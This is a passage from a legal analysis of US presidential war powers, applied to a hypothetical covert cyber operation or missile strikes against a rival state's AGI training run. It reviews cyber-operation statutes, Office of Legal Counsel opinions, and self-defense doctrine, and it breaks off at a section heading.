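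In a post on Lawfare, Chesney agreed with the law professor Marty Lederman that the 2001 AUMF plainly applied to the killing of bin Laden, so the authority did not have to come from the operation's label. He also discussed Lederman's suggestion that covert action law might have been a second source of authority. Option B has no link to al-Qaeda. A president could choose either the CIA or Cyber Command for the operation, but choosing Cyber Command would not create the hostilities that the 1991 criteria require.

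### How Congress changed the rule for cyber operations

Before 2018, officials disagreed about whether a secret military cyber operation outside a war zone needed a finding. The negotiators on that year's defense bill wrote that the executive branch had "squandered years" on the question. They complained that the Pentagon could propose only operations it was willing to conduct openly, from computers that others could trace to it. They saw no reason to allow clandestine military activity on land, at sea, in the air and in space but not in cyberspace.

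Congress responded by rewriting 10 U.S.C. 394. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity" for the purposes of the covert action statute. The definition expressly includes operations that the government does not intend to acknowledge, so the third criterion of 1991 no longer stands in the way. The president or the secretary of defense must authorize the operation, and it must fit at least one of three descriptions:

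- It is part of a military operation plan approved "in anticipation of hostilities or as directed by the President or the Secretary".
- It protects the country, or the Defense Department's networks and other assets, from attacks or malicious cyber activity, or it deters them.
- It supports "information related capabilities", a military term for tools that affect what an adversary knows or decides.

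The first description is awkwardly worded. Read broadly, it covers any cyber operation that the president directs, so Option B would qualify as soon as the president ordered it. But this reading would make the other two descriptions almost redundant, and courts usually avoid interpretations that make parts of a statute pointless. On a narrower reading, the operation must be part of a real military plan, which the Pentagon could write within 21 days.

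The president's lawyers could also rely on the second description, which mentions attacks as well as malicious cyber activity and does not require an attack to be under way or imminent. They could argue that spoiling the training run safeguards the United States against attacks that the rival might launch with a finished AGI system. But the rival has no known plan to attack. If merely possessing a dangerous capability were enough, the description would cover sabotage of almost any foreign weapons laboratory.

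Option B probably still fits section 394, mainly because the first description gives so much weight to the president's own direction. An opponent could argue that ruining a civilian computation in peacetime is not a "military" operation, whoever carries it out. The statute does not define "military", but the 1991 negotiators used control by a military commander as the test, and Cyber Command would have that control.

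### Does section 394 add power or only affirm it?

Even when an operation needs no finding, someone must still have the power to order it. Lawyers can read section 394 as granting that power or as confirming that it already exists, and the Congressional Research Service has used the language of both readings. In its 2022 report on definitions, it calls the 2018 amendment "the statutory authority" for clandestine military cyber operations. In its *Defense Primer*, it writes that the amendment "affirms" what the Defense Department may do.

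Supporters of the first reading can cite the opening of section 394, which requires the secretary of defense to prepare for cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized", to conduct them in defense of the United States and its allies. These operations may fall short of hostilities or take place where no hostilities are occurring. Congress plainly wanted the Pentagon to do more in cyberspace. If section 394 grants power, Option B falls into the first *Youngstown* category, where presidential power is greatest.

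The words "when appropriately authorized" support the opposite reading, since they seem to imply that the authorization comes from somewhere else. The subsection on operations short of hostilities is headed "Affirmation of authority". Under another subsection, the section may not be interpreted "to authorize specific military activities or operations". On this view, Congress decided how to classify clandestine cyber operations and left the president to find the power to order them in Article II or another statute.

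The text favors the second reading, though the provision still helps the president. Congress knew the military might conduct secret cyber operations in peacetime and chose to make them easier, so it would be hard to argue that Congress had forbidden them as a class. An older provision, section 954 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2012, also supports the president. It affirms that the Pentagon may, at the president's direction, conduct offensive cyber operations to defend the country, its allies and its "interests", and it subjects these operations to the law of armed conflict and the War Powers Resolution.

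Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, combined these sources in a 2020 speech. He started with the president's power under Article II, then said the president did not have to rely on it alone because Congress had also supported military cyber operations. Government lawyers would probably defend Option B the same way and avoid choosing between the two readings. A court might force them to choose, but a secret operation abroad is unlikely to be challenged in court.

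### Section 1642 and the campaign of attacks

Section 1642 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 comes closer to advance approval from Congress. If the National Command Authority determines that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the US government or people, it may let the secretary of defense use Cyber Command to stop or deter those attacks. The response must stay in foreign cyberspace and be "appropriate and proportional".

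Congress wrote the section mainly with Russian election interference in mind. According to the negotiators' statement in the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), the Senate's version covered only Russia, the House had no equivalent, and the negotiators added the other three countries. They also criticized the executive branch for "passivity", which they thought would encourage more aggression.

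Training an AI model does not meet the condition, because a rival running a computation on its own equipment in its own territory is not attacking anyone in cyberspace. The section does not mention future attacks or a change in the balance of power. A president who relied on it in the hypothetical case would need evidence of something else the rival had done.

Such evidence might exist. US agencies have warned since 2023 that Chinese state hackers, whom they call Volt Typhoon, have broken into the networks of American infrastructure operators. If the invented rival were one of the four named countries and were still doing this, the president could plausibly determine that its campaign was active. It is less clear whether stealing AI secrets would also count, because section 1642 does not define "attacks".

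Other parts of the same 2018 act suggest a narrow meaning of "attack". Section 1636 refers to "cyber attacks or other malicious cyber activities", which implies that some malicious activity is not an attack. Section 1654 lists the theft of intellectual property by cyber means separately from other threats to networks. But section 1642 counts attempts to influence elections as attacks, even though they may damage no computer. A president could argue that systematic theft from American AI companies does at least as much harm as those attempts.

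A single theft that ended last year would not be "ongoing", however valuable the stolen material. Even if the thefts continued, the section allows action only against "such attacks", so spoiling the training run would have to disrupt or deter the thefts. That connection is strongest if the rival is training its system with stolen software or data and keeps stealing more, because the president could then claim to be removing the reward for stealing. If the intrusions have nothing to do with the data center, they would only be a pretext for Option B. Even with a strong connection, the operation would have to be proportional to the thefts, and the loss of a national AGI project might greatly exceed the harm they had done.

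A later provision, section 1511 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023, applies to any foreign power that conducts such a campaign against the US government or critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their loss would seriously weaken the country. It could therefore cover the invented rival even if that rival were not one of the four countries already listed. But it drops the reference to attacks on the American "people", so the president would have to show that the AI company the rival robbed was critical infrastructure or that the rival had also attacked other protected targets.

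Option B does not have to satisfy section 1642, because the section includes a rule that nothing in it limits the secretary's authority to conduct clandestine operations in cyberspace. Opponents could still argue that Congress had no reason to require a campaign of attacks if the president could act without one, but the rule weakens that argument. Section 394 can therefore exempt Option B from a finding without any prior attack, although the president would then have to rely mostly on Article II for the power to give the order.

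### Who can approve the operation?

Section 394 lets the secretary of defense authorize a clandestine cyber operation, but presidential policy determines how much the secretary may approve alone. Obama's 2012 directive required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. Donald Trump replaced it in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The memorandum is classified, but Ney said in his 2020 speech that it allows the president to delegate defined powers to the secretary for time-sensitive operations.

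According to a statement at a 2019 congressional hearing, published by the Federation of American Scientists, new guidance from the administration and the 2018 defense act helped Cyber Command protect the 2018 elections from interference. Press reports in 2022 said a review under President Joe Biden kept much of the delegation. The terms in force in late 2026 are not public.

Some members of Congress should know more, because a 2019 law requires the secretary to notify the two armed services committees in writing within 15 days after the president delegates such powers. The secretary must notify them again within 15 days after approving a concept of operations under those powers, and that notice must list the countries where the military may act. If an earlier delegation covered the rival in the invented case, the secretary might be able to order Option B without going back to the president.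 But a secretary would be very unlikely to risk a confrontation with a nuclear power on the basis of an old delegation.

Recent operations offer little guidance on a stand-alone attack. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly credited Cyber Command with supporting both the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the January 2026 raid on Maduro. The administration claimed constitutional authority for each operation as a whole. These cyber operations supported military action under a commander, and the president announced the US role afterwards. They would therefore fit the 1991 criteria even if Congress had never amended section 394. Option B would depend on the amendment because it would not accompany an open military operation.

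### What Congress would learn about Option B

Under 10 U.S.C. 395, the secretary of defense must notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation". The term covers offensive and defensive operations by the armed forces that aim to have a cyber effect on a country with which they are not in hostilities, or with which the United States has not publicly acknowledged hostilities.

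The operation must also carry at least one medium or high risk, such as political retaliation, unintended detection, or harm beyond the target. The secretary can also choose to treat an operation as sensitive. Option B would almost certainly qualify, because planners could not honestly rate the risk of retaliation by a nuclear-armed rival as low.

The deadline for notifying the committees is counted from the operation, not the order. If the unit spent two weeks inside the network before it spoiled the training run, lawyers could dispute whether the intrusion was a separate operation that had already triggered the duty to notify. The Pentagon could also classify the early stage as intelligence collection, which has its own reporting rules. Committee members might then not learn of the plan until after the rival had noticed the damage.

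Under 10 U.S.C. 396, the secretary must also report the use of a cyber capability as a weapon within 48 hours if the military has approved the capability for that use under international law. The secretary must also brief the defense committees every quarter on military cyber operations, including clandestine ones. None of these rules requires consent from Congress. Sections 394 and 395 leave the War Powers Resolution unchanged, so its reporting duty and 60-day limit would still apply if Option B counted as hostilities.

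A cautious president could sign a finding for Option B anyway and assign the operation to Cyber Command, much as Obama used the SEALs in 2011. This would protect the operation against the charge that it was an unauthorized covert action. It would also change who was told about it, because section 395 exempts covert actions from the 48-hour notice and the reporting rules for findings would apply instead.

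## When does the president claim power to strike without Congress?

Options C and D are open attacks, so neither a covert action finding nor the law on military cyber operations would support them. Unless an existing statute applied, the president would have to claim the power under Article II. Executive branch lawyers test such a claim by asking whether the attack would serve important national interests and whether its expected nature, scope and duration would fall short of war in the constitutional sense. Option C could pass on a generous reading, but Option D probably could not. The main obstacle to both is that the rival has nuclear weapons and might retaliate.

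### From "make war" to "declare war"

The Constitution gives Congress the power "to declare War". The drafting committee had written "make war", and the Constitutional Convention debated the wording on August 17, 1787. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina thought a legislature would act too slowly, and his colleague Pierce Butler wanted to give the power to the president. James Madison and Elbridge Gerry then moved to replace "make" with "declare". According to Madison's notes, they meant to leave the executive "the power to repel sudden attacks".

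Roger Sherman of Connecticut disliked the new word because he feared it would narrow the legislature's power too much, but he also wanted a president who could repel an attack and not start a war. The delegates approved the change. Their debate supports letting a president fight back without waiting for Congress, but it gives little support to Option C, in which the United States would strike first at a state with no known plan to attack it.

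The delegates said less about limited attacks that neither repel an assault nor begin a full-scale war, and executive branch lawyers have based their argument on that gap. *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), quotes Alexander Hamilton and James Iredell, who both assured the public during ratification that the president could not declare war. OLC inferred that the founders wanted to stop presidents from starting a "full-scale war" alone, but neither man distinguished large wars from small ones in the quoted passages.

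Early practice is mixed. In 1801 President Thomas Jefferson sent warships to the Mediterranean with orders to sink or burn the ships of any Barbary state in North Africa that declared war. Tripoli did, and the Americans attacked one of its vessels. Jefferson then asked Congress for authority to "go beyond the line of defense", which it granted in February 1802. OLC counts the episode as an early presidential use of force and notes that Jefferson glossed over the attack's offensive nature when he reported it. His request still suggests that he thought he needed Congress's approval to go on the offensive, or at least thought it wise to say so.

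In *Bas v. Tingy* (1800), the Supreme Court distinguished a war between two whole nations from an "imperfect war" that is limited in place and extent. OLC relies on this distinction to argue that not every military operation is a war that Congress must declare. But it admits in a footnote that Congress had authorized the naval fighting with France that led to the case. The decision shows that a limited war can exist without a declaration, but it does not settle whether a president may start one without Congress's approval.

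Most legal scholars believe that the Constitution's Declare War Clause gave Congress substantial authority over starting wars, according to *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, an article in the *University of Chicago Legal Forum*. A persistent minority considers the power to declare war an anachronism. Courts have seldom settled the matter, so the military usually acts on the executive branch's own interpretation.

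### How a national interest came to be enough

Until the mid-twentieth century, presidents generally claimed a narrower power to send troops abroad, to protect American lives, property and certain rights under international law. In 1948 the Justice Department considered whether President Harry Truman could send troops to Palestine without Congress's approval. Its lawyers thought he could protect Americans and their property there, but warned that doing more would go "considerably beyond existing precedents".

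When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, President Truman ordered the navy and air force to support the South Koreans and consulted congressional leaders only the next day. His secretary of state, Dean Acheson, then sent Congress a list of 85 earlier military actions that presidents had ordered on their own authority. The list came from a 1941 Senate debate, where it had supported a narrower claim. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* explains that Acheson used it to show that presidents could use force to protect "the foreign policy of the United States". The current test used by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) still allows force for a similarly broad range of interests, but limits the scale of the fighting.

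### The opinions on Haiti, Bosnia, Libya and Syria

Just Security traces the limit to a 1994 OLC opinion. President Bill Clinton was sending troops to Haiti, whose army had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. OLC first found that the deployment was not contrary to the will of Congress and complied with the War Powers Resolution. It then examined the circumstances, nature, scope and duration of the planned deployment and concluded that it was not a war. The plan involved as many as 20,000 troops, but Haiti's legitimate government had invited them, no bombardment would precede their arrival, and the lawyers expected few casualties on either side.

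In 1995 Clinton planned to send another 20,000 troops to Bosnia to support a peace agreement. OLC again approved, but called ground troops an "essentially different, and more problematic" form of intervention. Troops are hard to withdraw once they are fighting, and by then Congress may have no real choice about going to war, which OLC saw as an argument for asking Congress at the outset. OLC also considered it relevant that the United States did not aim to conquer territory or change a regime.

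OLC's 2011 opinion on Libya set the threshold that matters most for Options C and D. A US-led air campaign there lasted over a week and used more than 600 missiles and precision-guided munitions. OLC wrote that only "prolonged and substantial military engagements" amount to war, typically those that expose US personnel to significant risk over a substantial period. Bombing a weak country from the air will rarely meet that description, even if it causes great destruction.

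The Syria opinion concerned a missile attack on three chemical weapons sites in April 2018, after the Syrian government had killed dozens of people with poison gas. President Donald Trump cited interests in regional stability, in relieving a humanitarian crisis, and in deterring the use and spread of chemical weapons. The Office of Legal Counsel knew of no earlier president who had relied on the third interest as a matter of US law, but accepted it because it resembled others that presidents had used.

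In assessing the scale of the operation, the lawyers noted that the attack took a few minutes, involved no US ground troops, and sent no US aircraft into Syrian airspace. They also asked whether the strikes could lead to a wider conflict with Syria or its allies, Russia and Iran. Officials told them this was unlikely and gave them supporting material. Planners had picked targets away from Russian soldiers, coordinated the airspace with Russia in advance, and timed the missiles to land at about four in the morning, when fewer people would be at the targets.

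Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who led OLC in 2003 and 2004, thought the opinion claimed an extraordinarily broad power to order air strikes. In *The New OLC Opinion on Syria*, Goldsmith (2018) nevertheless found that the opinion followed directly from ones written under President Barack Obama. By then lawyers from both parties had contributed to the test, so a future president could present the test as settled practice.

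### The opinion on capturing Maduro

In an opinion dated December 23, 2025, OLC applied the same test to a riskier operation, the Absolute Resolve raid to capture Nicolás Maduro. According to KEYT, OLC's lawyers wrote that Trump "could reasonably make the determinations necessary to order Absolute Resolve".

Just Security criticizes OLC for leaving the decision to the president in this way, but the approach differs less from earlier practice than that criticism suggests. In its summary of the Syria opinion, OLC had also said the president "reasonably determined" that the strikes would fall short of war, but in the body of the opinion the lawyers reached that conclusion themselves. An office that asks only whether the president's view is reasonable will approve more operations, because reasonable people can disagree about most close cases.

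The Maduro plan combined ground troops with a preparatory bombardment, while earlier opinions had approved ground troops and bombing separately. OLC conceded that the plan involved the forces "most likely to require congressional approval: boots on the ground". It also acknowledged that the bombardment planned to clear the way for them could indicate a war. The Haiti opinion had counted the lack of a preparatory bombardment in the president's favor, and the Libya opinion had done the same with the fact that no ground invasion would follow the bombing. For Venezuela, OLC cited the Haiti opinion to justify the troops and the Libya opinion to justify the bombing. Just Security calls this cherry-picking, and the charge is hard to answer because each earlier approval had depended partly on the absence of the other feature.

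The strike force included more than 150 aircraft and faced as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along its route. OLC still thought it "unlikely that even the full loss of the strike force" would produce the sustained casualties of a war in the constitutional sense. For comparison, it cited 40,934 US casualties in Vietnam. That figure covers only Americans killed in action, and about 58,000 died in all.

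Vietnam is a poor benchmark for how small an operation must be for a president to order it alone, because few people doubt that a war on that scale needs Congress's approval. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution largely because it believed that presidents had drawn it into Vietnam without giving it enough information or a real chance to stop. If losses on that scale were the threshold, Congress would get its say only after they had occurred.

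The lawyers called the risk that the raid would lead to war "the most difficult part of the analysis". According to Newsday, they saw significant dangers but judged an all-out war unlikely. They had asked what would happen if many Americans died or Venezuela fell into disorder, and officials "assured" them that no contingency plan existed for either event. OLC treated this as a reason to set those dangers aside. In 2018 it had instead given the planners credit for preparing against escalation. The newer approach rewards a president for not planning, even though a country can drift into war without a plan.

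Part of the opinion would be of little use against an AI program. Lawfare's Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, reports that OLC relied on the president's "inherent constitutional power to authorize law enforcement activities" because US prosecutors had indicted Maduro. A data center can't be indicted or arrested, so a president who ordered Option C would need a different reason for using force, but could still borrow OLC's reasoning about its scale.

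### The two operations against Iran

On June 22, 2025, US forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites. In his report to Congress the next day, Trump cited his constitutional authority as commander in chief and chief executive and his power to conduct foreign relations. He said he acted to advance vital national interests and to help defend Israel. He did not claim that any statute authorized the strikes.

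Trump claimed the same constitutional powers for the much larger war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. His report of March 2 listed missile sites, air defenses and command posts among the targets. He said the aims were to protect US forces in the region and the American homeland, keep shipping moving through the Strait of Hormuz, and defend allies. Anderson (2026) points out in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* that the report relied on Article II alone.

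By mid-March 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had apparently published no opinion on the 2025 strikes or the 2026 war. Its *OLC FOIA Electronic Reading Room*, where it posts memoranda of public interest, listed none, though it did include the Maduro memorandum and one on the 2020 killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. In April the State Department's legal adviser issued a memorandum on the war. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* describes it as a defense under international law, which is a separate question from the president's power under the Constitution.

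Anderson, a former State Department lawyer, thought the administration could easily show a national interest in the 2026 war with Iran, because both parties had worried about Iran's nuclear and missile programs for years. He found the scale of the war much harder to defend. Trump called the operation "massive and ongoing" and said that Americans might die. An opening strike killed Iran's supreme leader, and Iran fired back across the region. Anderson expected the administration to defend the war's scale with the Maduro opinion, because it makes danger to US troops the main measure of whether an operation is a war. By that measure, a president can justify almost any air campaign against a weaker state.

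The June 2025 strikes are the closer precedent for Option C. Both involve a one-night US attack on a technical program, motivated by fear of what the other state might do with the finished product. Iran responded in 2025 with a missile attack on a US base in Qatar, which it announced beforehand, and the fighting soon stopped. In 2026 its retaliation hit neighboring states and shipping, and The Jerusalem Post reports that the war paused only with a ceasefire on April 8, after 39 days. The scale of the US attack explains much of the difference, but lawyers should still be cautious about using one episode to predict how a state will respond to the next.

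### Would stopping an AI program serve a national interest?

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) would almost certainly accept that a strike on a foreign AI program serves an important national interest, because it asks only whether the president could reasonably see one. In 2018 it said that it did not aim to judge the interest's worth. Protecting Americans and allies from a state with a decisive military advantage fits categories of interest that OLC has accepted for decades.

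The president's lawyers might compare AGI with chemical weapons, but the comparison has weaknesses. A treaty bans chemical weapons, the UN Security Council had condemned their use in Syria, and the Syrian government had already killed people with them. No treaty bans AGI, American companies are trying to build it themselves, and the rival has not harmed anyone with its system. These differences would weaken the president's case abroad, but a president could still reasonably fear the system.

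An October 2002 opinion on Iraq is a closer model. OLC advised President George W. Bush that he could use force without Congress if he concluded that Iraq's development of weapons of mass destruction might endanger national security, either because Iraq might aim them at the United States or because it might use them to destabilize the region. A lawyer could make nearly the same argument about an AGI system. Bush never had to rely on this advice, because Congress authorized the Iraq war that same month.

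The Iraq opinion goes further than the test that OLC applied to Haiti or Syria, because it says little about the expected size of the war. A memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel (2001), written two weeks after September 11, also goes further. It claims that the president can strike terrorist groups and the states that shelter them even if they had no part in the attacks. In a letter to the Attorney General, Senator Durbin objected that opinions from 2001 and 2002 contradict OLC's own rule that war in the constitutional sense requires authorization from Congress. Anderson notes that the second Trump administration has so far kept to the two-part test. It could still revive the broader claims if that test became inconvenient.

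### Options C and D against a nuclear-armed rival

The table compares the two options on the points that OLC has considered in its published opinions.

| Point | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | None | None planned, though rescue teams might have to recover pilots |
| Duration | One night | 70 days |
| Targets | One data center and its power supply | Many sites |
| Danger to the attacking forces | Low, if the missiles come from a distance | High, because aircraft would return again and again |
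| Deaths inflicted | About 40 civilians | Unknown, probably far more |
| Nearest precedents | Syria in 2018; Iran in June 2025 | Kosovo in 1999; Iran in 2026 |

Option C looks much like the attack on Syria when judged by its first strike alone. If the rival had no nuclear weapons, OLC would very probably approve it. Expected civilian deaths would count against the plan, since OLC considers the casualties US forces inflict as well as those they suffer. But OLC has approved far more destructive campaigns.

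The main difficulty is the risk of retaliation. Planners could copy some of the precautions taken in 2018 by striking before dawn, avoiding anything connected with the rival's nuclear forces, and telling its leaders while the missiles were in flight that no further attack would come. But in 2018 these precautions served to keep a nuclear power out of the fighting, whereas Option C would hit a nuclear power's own territory. The rival's leaders might also see the training run as their best chance of security. Officials would need much better evidence than in 2018 before they told OLC that retaliation was unlikely.

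*War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* argues mainly that the test for striking without Congress is likely to prove "far more constraining" against a major power, even for limited military action. Presidents developed their current claims while fighting opponents that could do the United States limited harm, whereas a major power can quickly use massive force.

The opinions set no threshold for how likely escalation must be before a president has to go to Congress. OLC wrote in 2018 that "some risk of escalation" is not enough to make an operation a war. But if the purpose of the declare-war clause is to let Congress decide whether to expose the country to a full-scale war, even a small chance of an enormous war should weigh heavily. If the intelligence agencies put the chance of a nuclear response to Option C at 5 percent, a lawyer who considered only the probability could call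 that unlikely and approve the strike, even though a single warhead on a large city could kill more Americans in a day than OLC's Vietnam figure.

The reasoning in the Maduro opinion would not easily remove this problem. A president could send troops to Caracas without a plan for what came next, but any president would put US forces on alert and prepare for retaliation before firing missiles at a nuclear power. The lawyers could not then say that nobody had planned for a larger war.

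The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is probably the closest historical parallel. President John Kennedy's advisers urged him to bomb Soviet missile sites in Cuba before the missiles became operational, but he chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. Even in that emergency, Kennedy confronted a nuclear rival after Congress had stated its position. In late September it had passed a joint resolution declaring the United States determined to prevent, by arms if necessary, a foreign-backed military capability in Cuba that endangered US security.

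Lack of time is also a weaker excuse in the invented case than it first appears. The framers spoke of sudden attacks, when Congress could not act soon enough. Congress passed the AUMF of 2001 three days after the September 11 attacks, so 21 days would be enough for a vote if the leaders of both parties wanted one. A president could reply that a public debate would warn the rival, which might move its equipment or disperse the training run. That is a serious practical argument for secrecy, but neither of the two questions in OLC's test concerns secrecy or how much time Congress has to vote.

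Option D is much harder to defend. Ten weeks of bombing is prolonged by ordinary standards, and the aircrews would face a strong opponent's air defenses throughout. That comes close to OLC's description of war in the Libya opinion. The bombing would also exceed the 60-day limit of the War Powers Resolution.

The president's lawyers could cite NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, which lasted 78 days without express authorization from Congress. But Congress approved money for the campaign during the bombing, and OLC later concluded that this funding had authorized the campaign to continue. The 2026 war on Iran was shorter than Option D would be, and neither Yugoslavia nor Iran had nuclear weapons.

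A president might try to make Option D look smaller by approving strikes one week at a time. OLC judges the "anticipated" scope of an operation, so its judgment depends heavily on what officials say they anticipate. If a ten-week plan had already been written, the lawyers could approve a single week only by ignoring what they knew. They would be in a more awkward position if the president really had not decided whether to continue, because the strikes would risk retaliation from the first night.

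*War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* expects presidents to look for ways around these limits. They could return to older claims of nearly unlimited power, or argue from national self-defense, which OLC treats as a separate basis for force. They could also cite defense treaties or even prerogative, a claimed power to act outside the law in an emergency. Deterrence gives presidents another reason to avoid the limits, because a threat works only if the rival believes the president can carry it out. A president who wanted a rival to fear sabotage or strikes on its AI projects would not want OLC to announce that such strikes need Congress's approval. The article concludes that asking Congress in advance would be legally and politically safer than relying on any of these theories.

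### Does the test limit any president?

In Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, Goldsmith argues that the executive branch places no effective legal limits on itself and that only politics restrains a president. He knows of no case in which OLC used the scale of an operation to deny a president the power to use force. The scale standard appears only in opinions that approve force. He writes that the limit does not apply if a president "reasonably thinks or represents" that a fight will be short and safe for US troops.

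Goldsmith's evidence is strong but incomplete. As Just Security observes, OLC typically records its approvals but not its refusals. A president who is told informally that a plan needs Congress's approval may drop it or scale it back, and no opinion will record the change. Goldsmith ran the office for less than a year, so he would not have seen every such exchange. Still, OLC has had decades to publish a refusal, and a limit the public has never seen it apply is not very reassuring.

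Bob Bauer was Obama's White House counsel when the Libya campaign began. In Executive Functions' *Law and Process in the Iran Attack*, he writes that government lawyers defend a president's use of force with precedents that earlier executive lawyers created. He concedes that this can be, but is not always, "a rigged game". On this account, a later president could cite an approval of Option C to justify a strike on a less dangerous laboratory in a weaker country.

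Just Security argues that these operations are illegal, whatever OLC has advised. It calls the 2026 war on Iran unlawful and disputes the logic of the test. It argues that Congress's exclusive power to declare war does not imply that the president may order anything smaller, let alone that he and his own lawyers may decide what counts as smaller. Just Security also holds that the UN Charter binds the president, an objection also raised against covert action findings.

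Defenders of presidential power cite past practice. OLC has counted at least 125 occasions on which presidents acted without express authorization, and the Supreme Court gives weight to long practice when it decides how power is divided between the branches. Walter Dellinger, who led OLC in the 1990s, also argued that Congress gives the president considerable discretion over how to use the military by funding one that can fight anywhere at short notice. If Congress objects to how the president uses it, it can refuse to fund the operation.

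That argument is strongest for operations like those Congress has tolerated before. The recent examples OLC listed in 2018 range from Korea and Vietnam to Libya and Yemen, and none is a direct attack on a nuclear power's own facilities. Congress's years of silence about air strikes on weak states do not show that it has agreed to let a president risk nuclear war without its approval. In the invented case, the historical record therefore supports Option C much less than the number of precedents suggests.

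Anderson agrees with Goldsmith that the law often sets no absolute limit on presidents, but he argues that it still matters because it makes some actions easier than others. In June 2025 he predicted that the executive branch's own views would allow a limited strike on a nuclear site more readily than a campaign to overthrow a government. The strikes that month proved relatively uncontroversial. The war of 2026 fit the earlier opinions poorly, and he expected it to leave Trump more isolated and under greater scrutiny.

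The two Iran operations are weak evidence for Anderson's claim, because Trump ordered both. The larger war also killed more people and disrupted trade, so it would have met more resistance even with a perfect legal basis. And a president can act anyway and accept the political consequences afterwards. Proving the claim would require records of plans that changed because lawyers objected, and such records are usually secret.

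He may still be partly right, because military officers and career officials want legal cover before they act, and precedent makes that cover easier to give. The lawyers reviewing the Syria strikes asked about ground troops, duration and escalation, so planners who want approval know which features of an operation will raise objections. In the invented case, this would favor Option C over Option D, and a plan with a fixed list of targets, an end date and a way of contacting the rival's leaders that night.

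## Would a rival's AI breakthrough justify force in self-defense?

The rival's breakthrough in the invented case probably would not justify force in self-defense. US officials fear what the rival is building, but the rival has not attacked anyone, and nobody in the US government knows of a plan to do so. A president who invoked self-defense for Option C or D would be making two separate claims, one under the Constitution, which allows the president to defend the country without waiting for Congress, and one under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows a state to use force if it suffers an armed attack. Executive branch lawyers could accept the constitutional claim while most other governments rejected the Charter claim.

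### The constitutional power to defend the country

The constitutional claim appeals to presidents because it is free of the limit on scale that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) applies to other uses of force. If Option D counted as defense of the nation, ten weeks of bombing would not by itself make the order unconstitutional.

The main court decision on this question is the *Prize Cases* of 1863. After Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, President Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports while Congress was out of session, and the owners of captured ships sued. The Supreme Court upheld the blockade 5–4. Justice Robert Grier wrote that if a foreign nation invades, the president is "not only authorized but bound to resist force by force", and he left the president to decide how much force the crisis required. But he also wrote that a president has no power to start a war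 against a foreign nation. Under Option C, the United States would use force first, so the case supports the president only if a threat can count as an invasion.

Two weeks after September 11, government lawyers made a claim that comes close to justifying force against a rival's AI breakthrough. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *The President’s Constitutional Authority to Conduct Military Operations Against Terrorists* (2001), they wrote that the president must respond to an attack on the country "or other immediate, dangerous threat to American interests and security". Most of the cases they cited for this sentence concern a country already under attack. In *United States v. Smith* (1806), for example, Justice William Paterson thought that a president could pursue an invader into its own territory, but that only Congress could decide to go to war with a nation at peace.

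The lawyers also quoted Justice Joseph Story, who wrote in *The Apollon* (1824) that a government may sometimes need to go beyond the written law "to prevent an irreparable mischief". Story added that a court could consider only whether officials had broken the law, and the owner of the French ship they had seized won damages. The president has better support in *Mitchell v. Laird* (1973), where a federal appeals court said that necessity gives a president the authority to begin a war in a "grave emergency".

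The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law* (2002) made the limits of this power less clear. The lawyers thought that President George W. Bush could even remove Iraq's government to protect the national interest, and they did not separate defending the nation from pursuing its other interests. If they were right, a president hardly needs to claim self-defense. If the narrower test that OLC applied to Haiti and Syria governs ordinary uses of force, someone has to decide where defense begins, which neither opinion settles.

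The Constitution contains one clue about what the framers regarded as an emergency. Article I forbids US states to engage in war without consent from Congress unless they are invaded or "in such imminent Danger as will not admit of delay". A 21-day warning allows some delay. OLC cited this clause in both opinions to show that the framers knew how to require consent when they wanted it.

### What the UN Charter permits

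Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". Collective self-defense lets the United States defend an ally that has suffered an armed attack and asks for help.

The Charter does not define an armed attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. The United States has long argued that any unlawful use of force can qualify. A state that trains an AI system in its own territory meets neither standard, because it uses no force against anyone.

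Many governments accept that a state may also act shortly before an attack. The classic statement of this right comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been carrying men and supplies to rebels in Canada. In 1837 a British force crossed into US territory and set the ship on fire. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". The British envoy argued that the raid met this standard. Webster was not convinced, but he accepted an apology.

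Lawyers have since drawn from the correspondence two requirements that apply both before and after an attack. Force must be necessary, meaning that peaceful measures would not remove the danger, and proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than defense requires. The tribunal that tried Nazi leaders at Nuremberg quoted Webster's formula when it rejected the claim that Germany had invaded Norway in self-defense.

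Some scholars argue that no right to strike first survived the Charter, because Article 51 applies only if an attack "occurs". The Office of Legal Counsel disagreed in 2002, arguing that the drafters added Article 51 mainly to protect regional defense pacts in the Americas and that the word "inherent" preserved the older right in full. That history is a fair answer to the strict reading, but it supports only the right that existed in 1945. A president who relied on it would still have to meet Webster's formula or explain why it no longer applies.

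### How the United States widened the idea of imminence

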